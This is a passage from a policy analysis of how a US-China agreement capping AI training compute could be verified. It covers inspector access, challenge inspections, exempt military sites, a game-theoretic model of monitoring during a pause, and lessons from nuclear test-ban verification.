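An international body has less reason to spy than a rival state. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that a suspected state would find it harder to dismiss such a body's findings as politically motivated. But the body would struggle to hire experts. Inspectors at the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at the leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The chemical weapons agency also makes its staff leave after seven years. If AI inspectors faced the same rule, they might hesitate to accuse a company that could be their next employer.

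The United States and China might both accept inspectors from a neutral state, but few other countries have engineers who have run 100,000 chips at once. Most other countries also depend on one of the two for trade, chips or defence. A neutral team could still do simpler work, such as counting chips and checking seals.

Scher and colleagues combine rival and international inspectors. A joint technical body coordinates the monitoring, but no training run above 10^22 operations may start until American and Chinese inspectors at the site have approved it in writing. The technical body must also pass everything it learns to both governments. This assures each government that the body is hiding nothing, but the body then can't keep the host's secrets from the rival government.

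Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, would need a separate arrangement because of its disputed status. Scher and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency already inspects Taiwan's nuclear sites under an agreement between Taiwan, the United States and the agency, although Taiwan isn't a party to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. They suggest a similar agreement for AI.

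### Timing, notice and the right to refuse

If inspectors visit the 100,000-chip site every 90 days, the operator could start a training run that reaches the threshold the day after they leave, finish it 29 days later and spend two months removing the traces. Scheduled visits therefore work only if devices keep records between visits.

Resident inspectors would make such a plan much riskier. Scher cites the American nuclear regulator, which has kept full-time inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. A resident learns what a normal week looks like and may notice when something changes. But a resident from a rival state would have far more time to find recruits and pick up secrets.

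A host reveals least if inspectors come only when something looks wrong. But states have been reluctant to request such visits under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would therefore let unusual computing data trigger an inspection automatically. Faulty sensors would trigger inspections too, though. If 100 sites each produced one false alarm a year, inspectors would make 100 unnecessary visits, and hosts would soon object.

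Short notice makes it harder to hide evidence, while longer notice gives the host time to protect its secrets. Scher and colleagues allow 24 hours for a challenge inspection, during which officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site. An operator could not quietly remove 100,000 chips in a day but could easily delete files, so inspectors who want to check records need copies or fingerprints of the data that the operator handed over earlier.

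Scher and colleagues model their challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a suspected state can't refuse an inspection. Their draft, however, requires an executive council to approve each inspection by consensus. The council's first two members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. The veto might persuade both to sign, but it would make inspections unreliable in the two countries that matter most. Vetoing an inspection would still be risky, because it would make the evidence of a violation look stronger, and the draft lets a state with credible evidence take action itself, including military strikes as a last resort.

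A compromise would let the host keep inspectors out of a room as long as it answered their question another way, such as by letting them measure the power going into the room.

The draft also limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country. Suppose intelligence agencies suspect 200 buildings, know that one is a covert site, and can't tell which is more likely. Twenty visits would give inspectors a 10 per cent chance of finding it. Inspections on this scale can confirm a strong lead, but the lead has to come from other sources.

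### What inspectors may read and take away

Scher and colleagues would require the developer to show officials all its training code and data before a monitored training run. The officials would read this material under supervision, and a log would record what they opened. Inspectors could not remove data or storage devices from the site.

But the developer would have to give the technical body copies of the model on request, during training and afterwards. The draft limits the danger by banning new training runs above 10^24 operations, so the copied models would be weaker than today's best. If an agreement required copies of models trained with 10^26 operations, the technical body would hold some of the world's most valuable models, and intelligence services would want to break into it.

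Daley extends Vaynman's idea of demonstrable control into a standard he calls "filterability", under which the host should be able to check what inspectors keep and pass on as well as what they collect. A human reader can't fully meet this standard.

Software might do better than people at inspecting code. Scher suggests that an AI model could read a developer's code and report to inspectors only whether the code breaks the rules. The inspectors would have to be sure that the developer had submitted all its code and that nobody had tricked the model, and the developer would have to be sure that the software sent out nothing else.

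### A day at the 100,000-chip site

Suppose a hall with 40,000 of the site's chips stops sending records for 30 days, while the power meter shows heavy use. At full speed, the chips could have performed about 4 x 10^25 operations in that time, two-fifths of a threshold run. The company says that the recording equipment failed and that the chips were being used to answer customers' questions. Four inspectors arrive the next morning.

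| Time | What the inspectors do | How the host limits what they learn |
|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | hand in their phones and watches and walk through a scanner | supplies paper and a power meter that both sides have tested, and gives each inspector an escort |
| 09:00 | hear the company's explanation and mark on a floor plan what they want to see | leaves guard posts and backup power off the plan |
| 10:00 | check the seals on 59 servers chosen at random from the hall's 5,000 | covers screens and nearby racks; seals carry agreed numbers, so the makers' serial numbers stay hidden |
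| 12:30 | follow the outgoing cables and compare them with the declared layout | hides pumps and other equipment behind screens |
| 14:00 | choose 30 of the month's 720 hours and read the company's own job records for them | shows the time, the number of chips and the type of work, but covers project names and settings |
| 16:00 | question two technicians about the failure | has an official in the room |
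| 17:00 | write a one-page report | reads the report before it leaves, and keeps the inspectors' notes |

If someone had tampered with 5 per cent of the servers, inspectors who checked 59 would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that had been tampered with, provided the broken seals were visible. If the company had invented the records for 72 of the 720 hours, the inspectors would have about a 96 per cent chance of choosing at least one of those hours. They would still need evidence that the record was false, such as a power reading that didn't match it.

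The company would protect its code, its weights and its customers' data. The inspectors would learn the size of the hall, the rough age of the machines and what two of the technicians look like. They might confirm that the equipment failed and that the cables match the plan, but they couldn't be sure what the chips computed that month. The two governments could agree in advance to count unexplained chip time as training. The site would then be only 6 x 10^25 operations below the threshold.

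The inspectors might also come to a locked room that the host says an intelligence agency uses. The host keeps it locked but lets them measure the current in its power cable, which supplies 2 megawatts. That is enough for about 2,000 chips, which could perform only 2 per cent of a threshold run in a month. The inspectors therefore don't need to go in, as long as they are confident that no other cable enters the room.

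### Exempting military and intelligence sites

Governments will want to keep inspectors out of whole sites as well as single rooms. Scher and colleagues expect some armed forces and intelligence agencies to want no monitoring. Their draft still covers military and intelligence sites but allows more automated checks and less physical access for foreigners there. They acknowledge that separate rules could look unfair and make the agreement less viable.

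Exempting military sites from all inspection would keep a rival from studying military work, but would also create an obvious place to hide a forbidden training run. A government could declare a company's data centre a military site just before the run began.

The two countries could limit the damage by capping exempt chips. In the running example, 10,000 exempt chips would need 290 days to complete a threshold run, and 2,000 would need about four years. The cap would have to be on total computing capacity rather than the number of chips, or each side could replace old chips with faster ones.

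Better algorithms would weaken the cap over time. Even at the slowest rate of improvement that Barnett cites, in two years 10,000 exempt chips could produce the equivalent of today's threshold model in about a month. The parties would have to lower the cap regularly, and armed forces that relied on their chips would resist.

Inspectors could check a cap on the number of chips at a military base without entering the base, by counting chips at the gate before installation. A shared cap of, say, 10,000 chips would also let each government keep its real number secret, if the counting equipment reported only whether the total was still below the cap. But inspectors would have to search every vehicle large enough to carry a server, and military bases receive many of them. Satellite images could show extra cooling equipment, but ordinary military computers need cooling too.

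Exempting 10,000 chips from inspection may add little to what a cheating state could already have. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the two governments might fail to locate 1.5 per cent of chips, which would come to about 300,000 of today's advanced chips, or 30 times a cap of 10,000. The greater danger is that a state could move its hidden chips into an exempt site, which would have guards and plenty of power, and which inspectors could not enter. A cap would therefore do little good unless the armed forces also let inspectors check what goes into exempt sites.

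### Access to researchers

An agreement that restricts research would bring inspectors into contact with many more people. Scher's catalogue of 28 mechanisms for verifying such restrictions includes eight for finding covert projects, 12 for monitoring declared organisations and five for checking how declared chips are used. The remaining three are meant to stop dangerous AI systems and methods from being developed or spreading.

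Scher informally ranks the mechanisms in each group by their costs and benefits. For covert projects, he ranks whistleblowers first, ahead of interviews and search warrants. For declared organisations, he ranks code review by AI first and full-time auditors second. He warns that some of the 28 mechanisms aren't ready for use and others may prove undesirable.

His search warrants would need approval from an international judge whose appointment the host country had accepted. This would keep the host's police from protecting a local company and stop foreign officials from searching whatever they liked. One of the host's own officials could attend interviews, which would make it harder for the interviewer to recruit the researcher. But a researcher who worked on a secret government project would be very unlikely to admit it in front of that official, so these interviews would be more useful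 for catching a company that was deceiving its own government.

Scher also suggests polygraph tests, although he notes that their reliability for screening has not been scientifically established. A less intrusive option is to have at least five employees from different parts of an organisation regularly sign a statement that it isn't doing forbidden research. No foreigner would need to meet them. The statement would prove little by itself, but an organisation that wanted to cheat would have to either find five employees willing to lie or hide the research from those who sign.

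### Four proposals compared

The table compares the draft by Scher and colleagues with Plan A, the three-layer inspectorate that Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose, and Daley's warning-only agreement.

| Term | Scher and colleagues | *Introducing Plan A* | Andersson Sundén and colleagues | Daley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who inspects | American and Chinese inspectors, with a joint technical body | auditors from the rival state | a new international organisation | a jointly governed secretariat |
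| When they visit | continuous monitoring, with inspectors present to approve larger runs | audits of licensed data centres and chip factories | after anomalies or requests, with routine visits to the most important sites | when evidence suggests a breach |
| Notice | 24 hours for a challenge inspection | not stated | not stated | not stated, but the process must be rapid |
| What they can see | chips, training code and data | activity in almost all data centres | mainly remote data, then the site | narrow records of chip use, then agreed parts of the site |
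| What leaves the site | reports, and copies of models on request | model weights stay inside; guards search people for storage devices | monitoring data | only what the agreed check needs, as far as possible |
| Who can order a special visit | the United States and China together | not stated | an automatic trigger or a member state | the secretariat can request one |
| Military sites | fewer foreign visits, more automated checks | no exemption described | not stated | not stated |
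| Evidence that states would accept | none; the draft says the political will is lacking | reasons why China might agree; American support assumed | none; the question is set aside | none; a shared interest is assumed |

Plan A largely avoids the problem of inspectors stealing research by making the research public. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence by a staff member of the AI testing organisation METR, explains that anyone could see almost everything a company's researchers see, including training code. Only the weights, customers' data and a few other things would stay secret. The post supports the idea but calls it "a very tall order", because companies would lose extremely valuable secrets and the United States would give up much of its lead over China.

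In the comments on *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A, one reader preferred to keep the research secret and have the United States and China station officials in each other's laboratories. Another replied that if someone discovered a very efficient way to build superintelligence, both governments would learn of it and either could use it secretly. Resident inspectors could therefore spread the capability that the agreement was meant to hold back.

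Daley's proposal exposes the least, but it depends on speed. He warns that the other side gets information but no warning if it detects a forbidden run after the developer has copied the model. Suppose the site reports once a week and, as in the draft by Scher and colleagues, a state has five days to explain an anomaly and 24 hours to admit inspectors. Inspectors might then arrive 13 days after a secret run began, when 100,000 chips would have finished 45 per cent of it. A dispute over whether the visit was justified could easily use up the remaining 16 days.

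None of the four proposals offers direct evidence that Washington or Beijing would accept its terms. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to stop, but they expect this to change if leaders come to understand the danger. They cite many earlier treaties with similar provisions, but note that these precedents show only that a measure is feasible, not that it would work for AI.

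*Introducing Plan A* argues that China might agree because it shares some American fears and is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. It gives much less reason to expect American agreement, because the scenario assumes a wise president. The AI Futures Project calls Plan A "a recommendation, not a prediction". People who don't believe in the danger have little reason to admit foreign auditors, and Semafor reports that supporters of faster AI development have already criticised the plan because they reject the idea that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity.

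Andersson Sundén and colleagues assume that states have already agreed to a treaty and ask what inspections it would need. Daley assumes that both countries want to avoid surprises, and says a leading country that expected a lasting, decisive advantage would have no reason to take part. His proposal fits the two governments' public positions best because it doesn't limit anyone's progress and starts with sharing records rather than admitting visitors, but neither government has offered to share such records.

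### Do existing audits set a precedent?

AI companies already let some outsiders examine their work. METR questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta for a report on the risk of losing control of AI. According to Planned Obsolescence, METR had to show how each question related to that risk and couldn't simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could remove anything they wanted from the published report. For months, only a small group at METR could see and discuss all the information.

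In METR's first embedded exercise, one METR employee tested a company's safeguards for three weeks and couldn't tell even his own manager how it was going. A company can therefore admit an outsider and still limit who learns the results. But this company set such strict limits while cooperating voluntarily with evaluators it knew. It would probably demand stricter ones for inspectors from a rival state.

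California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but doesn't require them to admit an outside auditor. In September 2026, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that calls for internal controls and an external auditor. The Associated Press described it as a promise to "self-police". An auditor that a company chooses and pays won't reassure the Chinese government, though it may reassure the company's board.

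The European Commission has the power that comes closest to foreign inspection. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, it can evaluate general-purpose models offered in Europe, including American and Chinese ones, and request access to their source code. Developers have to accept this to sell in Europe, which suggests that market access can persuade a company to open up to a foreign authority. This is much weaker evidence about access to military secrets, because the Act doesn't apply to AI used only for military or national security purposes.

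Domestic inspectors can be very intrusive. Scher and colleagues point out that American meat producers may not slaughter animals unless a government inspector is present. A company can tolerate such an inspector because he answers to the same courts, and its own government gains nothing by weakening the country's industry. Prosecutors can charge him if he sells a secret, whereas a rival government may reward its inspector for stealing a training method.

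Evaluators from allied countries pose some risk, but less than evaluators from rivals. A European official might pass an American company's methods to a European competitor, which would cost the company money. But Europe is unlikely to use a map of the company's site to plan an attack, whereas China might in a war over Taiwan. An American government that trusted European evaluators could therefore reasonably refuse Chinese evaluators the same access.

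Domestic audits could still reduce what foreign inspectors need to see. Scher and colleagues propose that foreign inspectors accompany a country's own officials as they gather its chips into declared sites. Audits of training code could work in a similar way. The host's regulator would read the code, and foreign inspectors would confirm, without seeing the code themselves, that the audit took place and covered the right machines. They would have to trust the regulator to report any violation, even one its own government had ordered, and neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to trust the other's regulator that much.

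## How much uncertainty could governments accept?

Some violations would escape any mix of satellites, devices and inspectors. Before they sign an agreement, governments therefore have to decide how large a breach the verification system must be able to find, how likely it must be to find one, and how quickly. Each of these figures means little without the others. For example, a system that is equally likely to find a breach in any month, and has a 90 per cent chance of finding it within a year, has only about a 17 per cent chance of finding it during a 29-day training run.

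In the 1980s, American arms negotiators adopted a verification standard based on the size of a violation and how soon it could be detected. Paul Nitze, who negotiated the INF Treaty, wanted to be able to detect any militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively", according to New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification*. James Baker, the secretary of state during the START talks, added that the United States should be able to spot patterns of small violations that posed no immediate danger. The standard doesn't require certainty, and New Paradigms Forum's *Challenges of Knowing and Not Knowing* notes that context largely determines what kind of verification is good enough.

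When the Senate considered START in 1992, American intelligence agencies couldn't be sure of detecting every violation. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported that the military's Joint Staff had repeatedly judged the resulting risk to be low. Each side had thousands of warheads, so a few hidden ones would have changed little. A hidden AI training run could matter much more, because it could produce a model well beyond anything the other side had. Once the developer had trained and copied that model, it would be too late for the other side to prevent it.

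### Why a pause gets harder to protect

The time available for a response can shrink even while both countries comply. Gan shows this with a model of a leader and a follower six months behind. At first, about 81 per cent of the follower's progress comes from methods that spread from the leader, and the rest from its own research. If the leader stops, the follower has less left to copy as it gets closer, so it takes 12 months to catch up rather than six. The response window is this catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart development.

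During a pause, companies keep installing chips, and Gan assumes that the total doubles every six months. A follower that starts cheating later has more chips to cheat with. It would need 8.61 months to catch up if it started at month 12, and only 5.74 months if it started at month 24, although it is still as far behind as on the first day. A monitoring system that takes ten months to find a breach would therefore be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow at month 12.

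Gan uses invented values to work out when monitoring is worthwhile. A pause that both countries keep is worth 2.5 to each, and a race is worth 1.0. A country that secretly resumes development gets 3.2 if the other doesn't respond in time. If the other finds out in time, it also resumes development, and each gets 1.0. Compared with keeping the pause, cheating therefore gains 0.7 if it works and loses 1.5 if it fails, so a 32 per cent chance of timely detection is enough to remove the average gain.

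Reaching that 32 per cent takes more monitoring when the window is shorter. Let m be the average number of findings per month that the monitoring would produce against a cheater, and let w be the response window in months. The pause holds only while

0.383/w ≤ m ≤ 0.0556

To deter cheating, the monitoring level m must be at least 0.383/w, where w is the window in months, because the chance of detection then reaches 32 per cent. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than a race to each country, and Gan sets the cost of monitoring at 27 times m, so neither country will accept an m above 1.5/27. The two limits are equal when the window is 6.89 months. If the window is shorter, deterring cheating takes more monitoring than either country would accept.

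| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Least monitoring that deters (m) | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring (a race is worth 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

In this example, both countries have reason to keep the pause through month 18.9. If monitoring cost half as much, they would have reason to keep it through month 31.8, when too little of the planned 36 months would remain for a country advancing in secret to catch up. If monitoring cost twice as much, they would never begin the pause. At the original monitoring cost, if the leader needed two months to restart, they would have reason to keep the pause only through month 10.9. Plan A's pause is meant to last five years.

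More evenly matched countries would have less time. A follower six months behind the leader but with as much compute could catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. These two countries could not start a pause at Gan's original monitoring cost, but they could at half that cost.

The countries could extend a pause by committing to the same amount of safety research and checking that both do it. In Gan's example, this lowers the risk of catastrophe under the agreement, which makes cooperation more valuable and extends it through month 25.5.

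### What the numbers leave out

These dates aren't forecasts. Gan had no evidence for the value he put on winning, and he took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from judgements by the AI Futures Project. He also treats being overtaken during the pause as a serious loss in itself, although in his simulation a leader that ignored the cheating for the full 36 months lost its lead but still reached the final milestone first. His model also leaves out false alarms. The finding that the window shrinks is more reliable than any of the dates, because it follows from the growth in compute and appears in every variation that gives the countries a window to begin with.

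Gan counts the resources that monitoring uses but leaves out the secrets it exposes, which is the largest omission. Including them would end an agreement sooner or prevent it. If each unit of monitoring exposed secrets worth 75 per cent of the resources it used, the pause in his example could not begin. Leaked training methods might also help the follower catch up faster, which would shorten the window. Devices that reported very little would reduce both effects.

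A government may also want more than deterrence. With a 32 per cent chance of detection, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Even at the start of the pause, the most monitoring that either country would pay for gives only a 49 per cent chance of timely detection. A government that insisted on 90 per cent would need about three and a half times as much monitoring. Two governments could therefore agree on all the technical facts and still disagree about whether the monitoring was good enough, because one wanted only to deter cheating and the other wanted to be confident of stopping it.

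### Responding to a breach

Monitoring deters cheating only if the other side would act on what it found. In Gan's example, the country that discovers a breach restarts development because a race is worth 1.0 to it and continuing to wait is worth 0.6. But when Gan used the much higher risks from the scenario behind his model, in which a race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, the leader preferred to keep waiting, so the follower could cheat without fearing a response. The threat to restart became believable only after about six months of safety research had made a race less deadly, and by month 10.4 monitoring had become too expensive.

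Debates about abolishing nuclear weapons raise the same problem. The Carnegie Endowment (2010) pointed out that even with perfect verification, other states would still have to deter and defeat a state that broke the ban.

Daley proposes that the two countries agree in advance on graduated penalties, such as tighter inspection or suspending access to each other's markets. A government is more likely to impose these penalties than to restart a race that it thinks may kill everyone. But with Gan's values and a 50 per cent chance of detection, a penalty would have to be at least 1.4 to deter cheating, twice the gain from cheating successfully. Losing market access might be a large enough penalty, but the cheater would still have the model.

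Discovering a secret training run late would probably do less harm under the agreement in Daley's reference case, which requires only declarations, than under a pause. The other country would have kept developing its own models, so the secret run would not leave it as far behind.

### The argument over muffled explosions

The Stimson Center, an American think tank, observes that assessments of whether an agreement is verifiable depend on assumptions about the other side's motives, the military value of cheating and the possible responses. In *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, the political scientist Nancy Gallagher (1990) treats the evaluation of cooperation as itself a political problem. She finds that governments agree on verification when the important players want a treaty and think that workable checks won't have intolerable drawbacks. Players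 who don't want a treaty can make the real difficulties worse to block it.

Opponents of a nuclear test ban could point to a real difficulty in detecting violations. In the summer of 1958, experts from eight countries met in Geneva and concluded that a workable system for detecting nuclear tests was feasible. According to Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, they had seismic measurements from only one underground explosion. At the suggestion of Edward Teller, a physicist who opposed a ban, scientists at RAND then calculated that exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity could weaken its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. If they were right, the proposed system could miss an explosion 20 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

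At a second meeting in late 1959, one Soviet scientist said that a cavity would make essentially no difference, and another said that it might even strengthen the signal. Harold Brown, a physicist in the American delegation, told the head of the Atomic Energy Commission in a secret telegram that the Soviet experts accepted the theory in private and denied it in the formal sessions (*Telegram From Harold Brown to McCone*). Brown wanted the United States to resume testing, so he was not a neutral witness. Hans Bethe, an outspoken supporter of arms control, also defended the theory at the meeting, which is better evidence that the objection was sound.

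Brown reported that engineers could wash out a cavity large enough for a 75-kiloton explosion in as little as two years, for less than $20 million, and that a crew of two could do most of the work. Inspectors would also have trouble finding the site, because seismometers could locate a tremor only to within about 2,000 square kilometres, ten times the area the experts had assumed in 1958. Bethe told the Soviet delegation that finding radioactive debris by drilling would take 50,000 years.

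The two delegations also drew different conclusions from the same explosions. They disagreed about how a bomb's yield (Y, in kilotons) determines its seismic magnitude (M):

- American scientists: M = 3.65 + log Y
- Soviet scientists: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

For a one-kiloton explosion, the American formula gives a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviet one gives 4.2. Small earthquakes are much more common than larger ones, so this gap led to very different estimates of how many earthquakes a year were at least as strong as such an explosion. The Americans estimated 25,000 worldwide, and the Soviet delegation's final figure was 3,000. Barth found that every scientist's position matched his nationality, even though the Americans disagreed among themselves about a test ban. The data were uncertain enough to support both positions, and Barth found no evidence that the Soviet scientists were insincere or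 that the Americans had instructions to emphasise disagreement.

Brown thought an inadequate control system would be worse than none, because it would falsely reassure the public and send inspectors to the most sensitive Soviet sites based on intelligence that couldn't distinguish a nuclear test from other secret work. He suggested banning underground explosions only above about 100 or 150 kilotons, because these would be much harder to hide. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a limit of 150 kilotons.

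Governments could adjust an AI agreement in the same way. A limit of 10^27 operations would be easier to verify than one of 10^26, because a covert site would need ten times as many chips or ten times as long to exceed it. But each side could then secretly carry out runs ten times as large without violating the agreement.

### Sound objections and impossible standards

Muffling was still an issue when the US Senate debated a comprehensive test ban in 1999. Shortly before the vote, the CIA said it couldn't determine whether two recent events at a Russian test site had been nuclear explosions. By then, opponents had spent months secretly preparing briefing books against the treaty, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Senate rejected the treaty.

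The opponents had a point about muffling. The United States had tried it years earlier in a nuclear explosion called Sterling, and the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) still listed it as one of two ways of hiding a test that deserve serious discussion. The other was keeping the explosion too small to detect. But better monitoring had made evasion harder by then, and the study explains that even a fully muffled, or "fully decoupled", explosion sends out some seismic waves. A country could probably hide a small test this way, so the important question is how much it would learn from one.

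Some opponents of the test ban treaty never addressed how much uncertainty would be acceptable. In 1998 Senator Trent Lott called the treaty "unverifiable and ineffective" (Congressional Research Service, 2001). A critic who says only that a treaty is unverifiable hasn't said what level of detection would be enough, so no improvement can satisfy him. Daley describes how opponents of a test ban could choose the assumptions that made cheating easiest, then treat any remaining possibility of cheating as a reason to reject the ban.

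Better verification could answer some, but not all, of the Reagan administration's objections to limits on nuclear testing. The administration rejected two treaties from the 1970s that limited the size of underground explosions because it doubted that anyone could verify them. In 1987 it began to negotiate stronger checks, which the next administration completed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*. But Gallagher notes that the Reagan administration also said a complete ban was not a priority even if it could be satisfactorily verified.

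The possibility that researchers could make important discoveries with eight chips is a serious problem for a ban on AI research, but it is irrelevant to a limit of 10^26 operations per training run, which eight H100s would take almost 1,000 years to reach. A much stronger objection to the limit is that a state could split one large run among many small sites, as engineers are already learning to do. Critics who raise this objection should be able to say how many chips a state could hide, for how long, and what evidence would show that the risk had become tolerable.

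Supporters of verification should have to meet the same test as its critics. *Verification*, a study by the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, criticised enthusiasts who claimed that satellites could read car number plates from 200 kilometres up, as well as people who dreamed up bizarre ways to cheat. It concludes that there is no general answer to how much verification is enough, and that governments have to settle the question when they negotiate each agreement.

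Governments have accepted very different levels of uncertainty in past agreements, even when the weapons were similarly dangerous. *Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scored the verification rules of 31 agreements from 0 to 100. Treaties on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points more on average than those on low-risk ones. But START and the Biological Weapons Convention, which cover similarly dangerous weapons, scored 58.7 and 18.8. Wan and colleagues think the political conditions of the negotiations explain such cases better than the danger of the weapons does. This is an informed judgement rather than a statistical finding, because they chose the scoring weights themselves and did not measure political conditions separately.

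### How fear of spying can feed demands for access

Domestic arguments over adequacy can also make secrecy worse. Daley describes a feedback loop, which the 100,000-chip site from the running example can illustrate.

1. The site reports each month how much of its chip time went to training. The company realises that its rival is using these reports to predict when new models will appear, so its government agrees to release only half-yearly totals.
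2. One total shows that 20 per cent of the chip time went to training. The company says this was a series of small permitted runs, but a single 29-day threshold run would have used only 16 per cent.
3. Critics in the rival country say that the agreement has become unverifiable, and demand the site's detailed job records.
4. Those records would reveal the company's training methods, so its government becomes more afraid of spying and offers even less.

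AI systems might find signs of a secret training run in the half-yearly totals, but they could also extract commercial and military secrets from them. Daley therefore thinks that a technically stronger monitor could make agreement harder.

Parts of the loop appeared in the nuclear talks. According to SIPRI, Washington considered promises to disarm empty without adequate controls, while Moscow considered inspections without disarmament to be espionage. The arms control specialist Pierce Corden describes how the United States demanded both seismic stations on Soviet territory and on-site inspections after the muffling theory appeared. But the loop isn't inevitable. American negotiators cut the number of inspections they wanted from 20 a year to seven between 1960 and 1963, and in the INF talks they gave up their demand for access to almost any site. Daley argues for the loop from history, and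 nobody has measured how strong it would be for AI.

### Could joint trials come first?

Daley first proposes measuring how much information monitoring leaks. A technical body would test how much a rival could learn by asking repeated questions or combining the answers with other data. It would also limit how long anyone could keep the data. Daley cites research that reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but accepts that this doesn't show the method would work against a hostile government across a whole agreement. The method also can't control what intelligence agencies infer from other sources.

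Daley would also test critics' claims about evasion before they become political. The testers would agree on what kind of cheater to assume, disclose their funding, repeat one another's work and state how uncertain their results were. Some findings would have to stay secret, because a detailed study of evasion also shows how to cheat. In 1959 some Americans were reluctant to tell the Soviet Union about muffling for that reason. Daley suggests that a panel with security clearances, or one that both countries trust, could protect the methods and publish the conclusions.

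Expert panels haven't ended the argument over nuclear tests. The US National Academies reviewed the technical objections from the 1999 debate, including muffling, in Arms Control Association's *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban*, but only after the Senate had voted. Their next study appeared in March 2012. The following day, Spring (2012), a critic at the conservative Heritage Foundation, replied in *CTBT* that technically knowledgeable people still disagreed. Even when a panel shows which objections have evidence behind them, senators may still refuse to accept the remaining risk.

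Joint trials by the two countries might do more, especially before either has a negotiating position to defend. Daley's main example is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades on methods for verifying a complete nuclear test ban. Its work shows that technical cooperation can come before political agreement, but the group worked within existing arms control institutions, and AI has no equivalent institutions.

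Scientists have tried to move faster. In *Memorandum From Killian to Kistiakowsky*, James Killian, formerly President Eisenhower's science adviser, proposed telling the Soviet Union everything about muffling and then agreeing on experiments, including nuclear explosions, to find out whether it worked. He hoped for results in two years rather than three to five. The 1958 experts took only two months, but their haste caused trouble later, when new explosions produced less encouraging data and the Soviet delegation treated the original report as binding and refused to reopen it.

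Daley wants the two sides to test in short cycles and expect to revise the results. In one trial, a team could secretly run a forbidden job on a small cluster while a second team tried to detect it with power meters and recorded network traffic. A third team could see how much of the training method it could reconstruct from the same data. This could take months rather than decades, but the teams would have to repeat it for each new generation of chips, whereas seismologists could keep using recordings of old earthquakes.

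Even Killian's two years may be too long. In the scenario behind Gan's model, AI takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering for machine learning to surpassing human scientists in every field. Trials would have to begin well before that, probably before Washington and Beijing had agreed to negotiate limits. Daley suggests that each country could start with its own exercises, or that scientists from both could begin unofficially.
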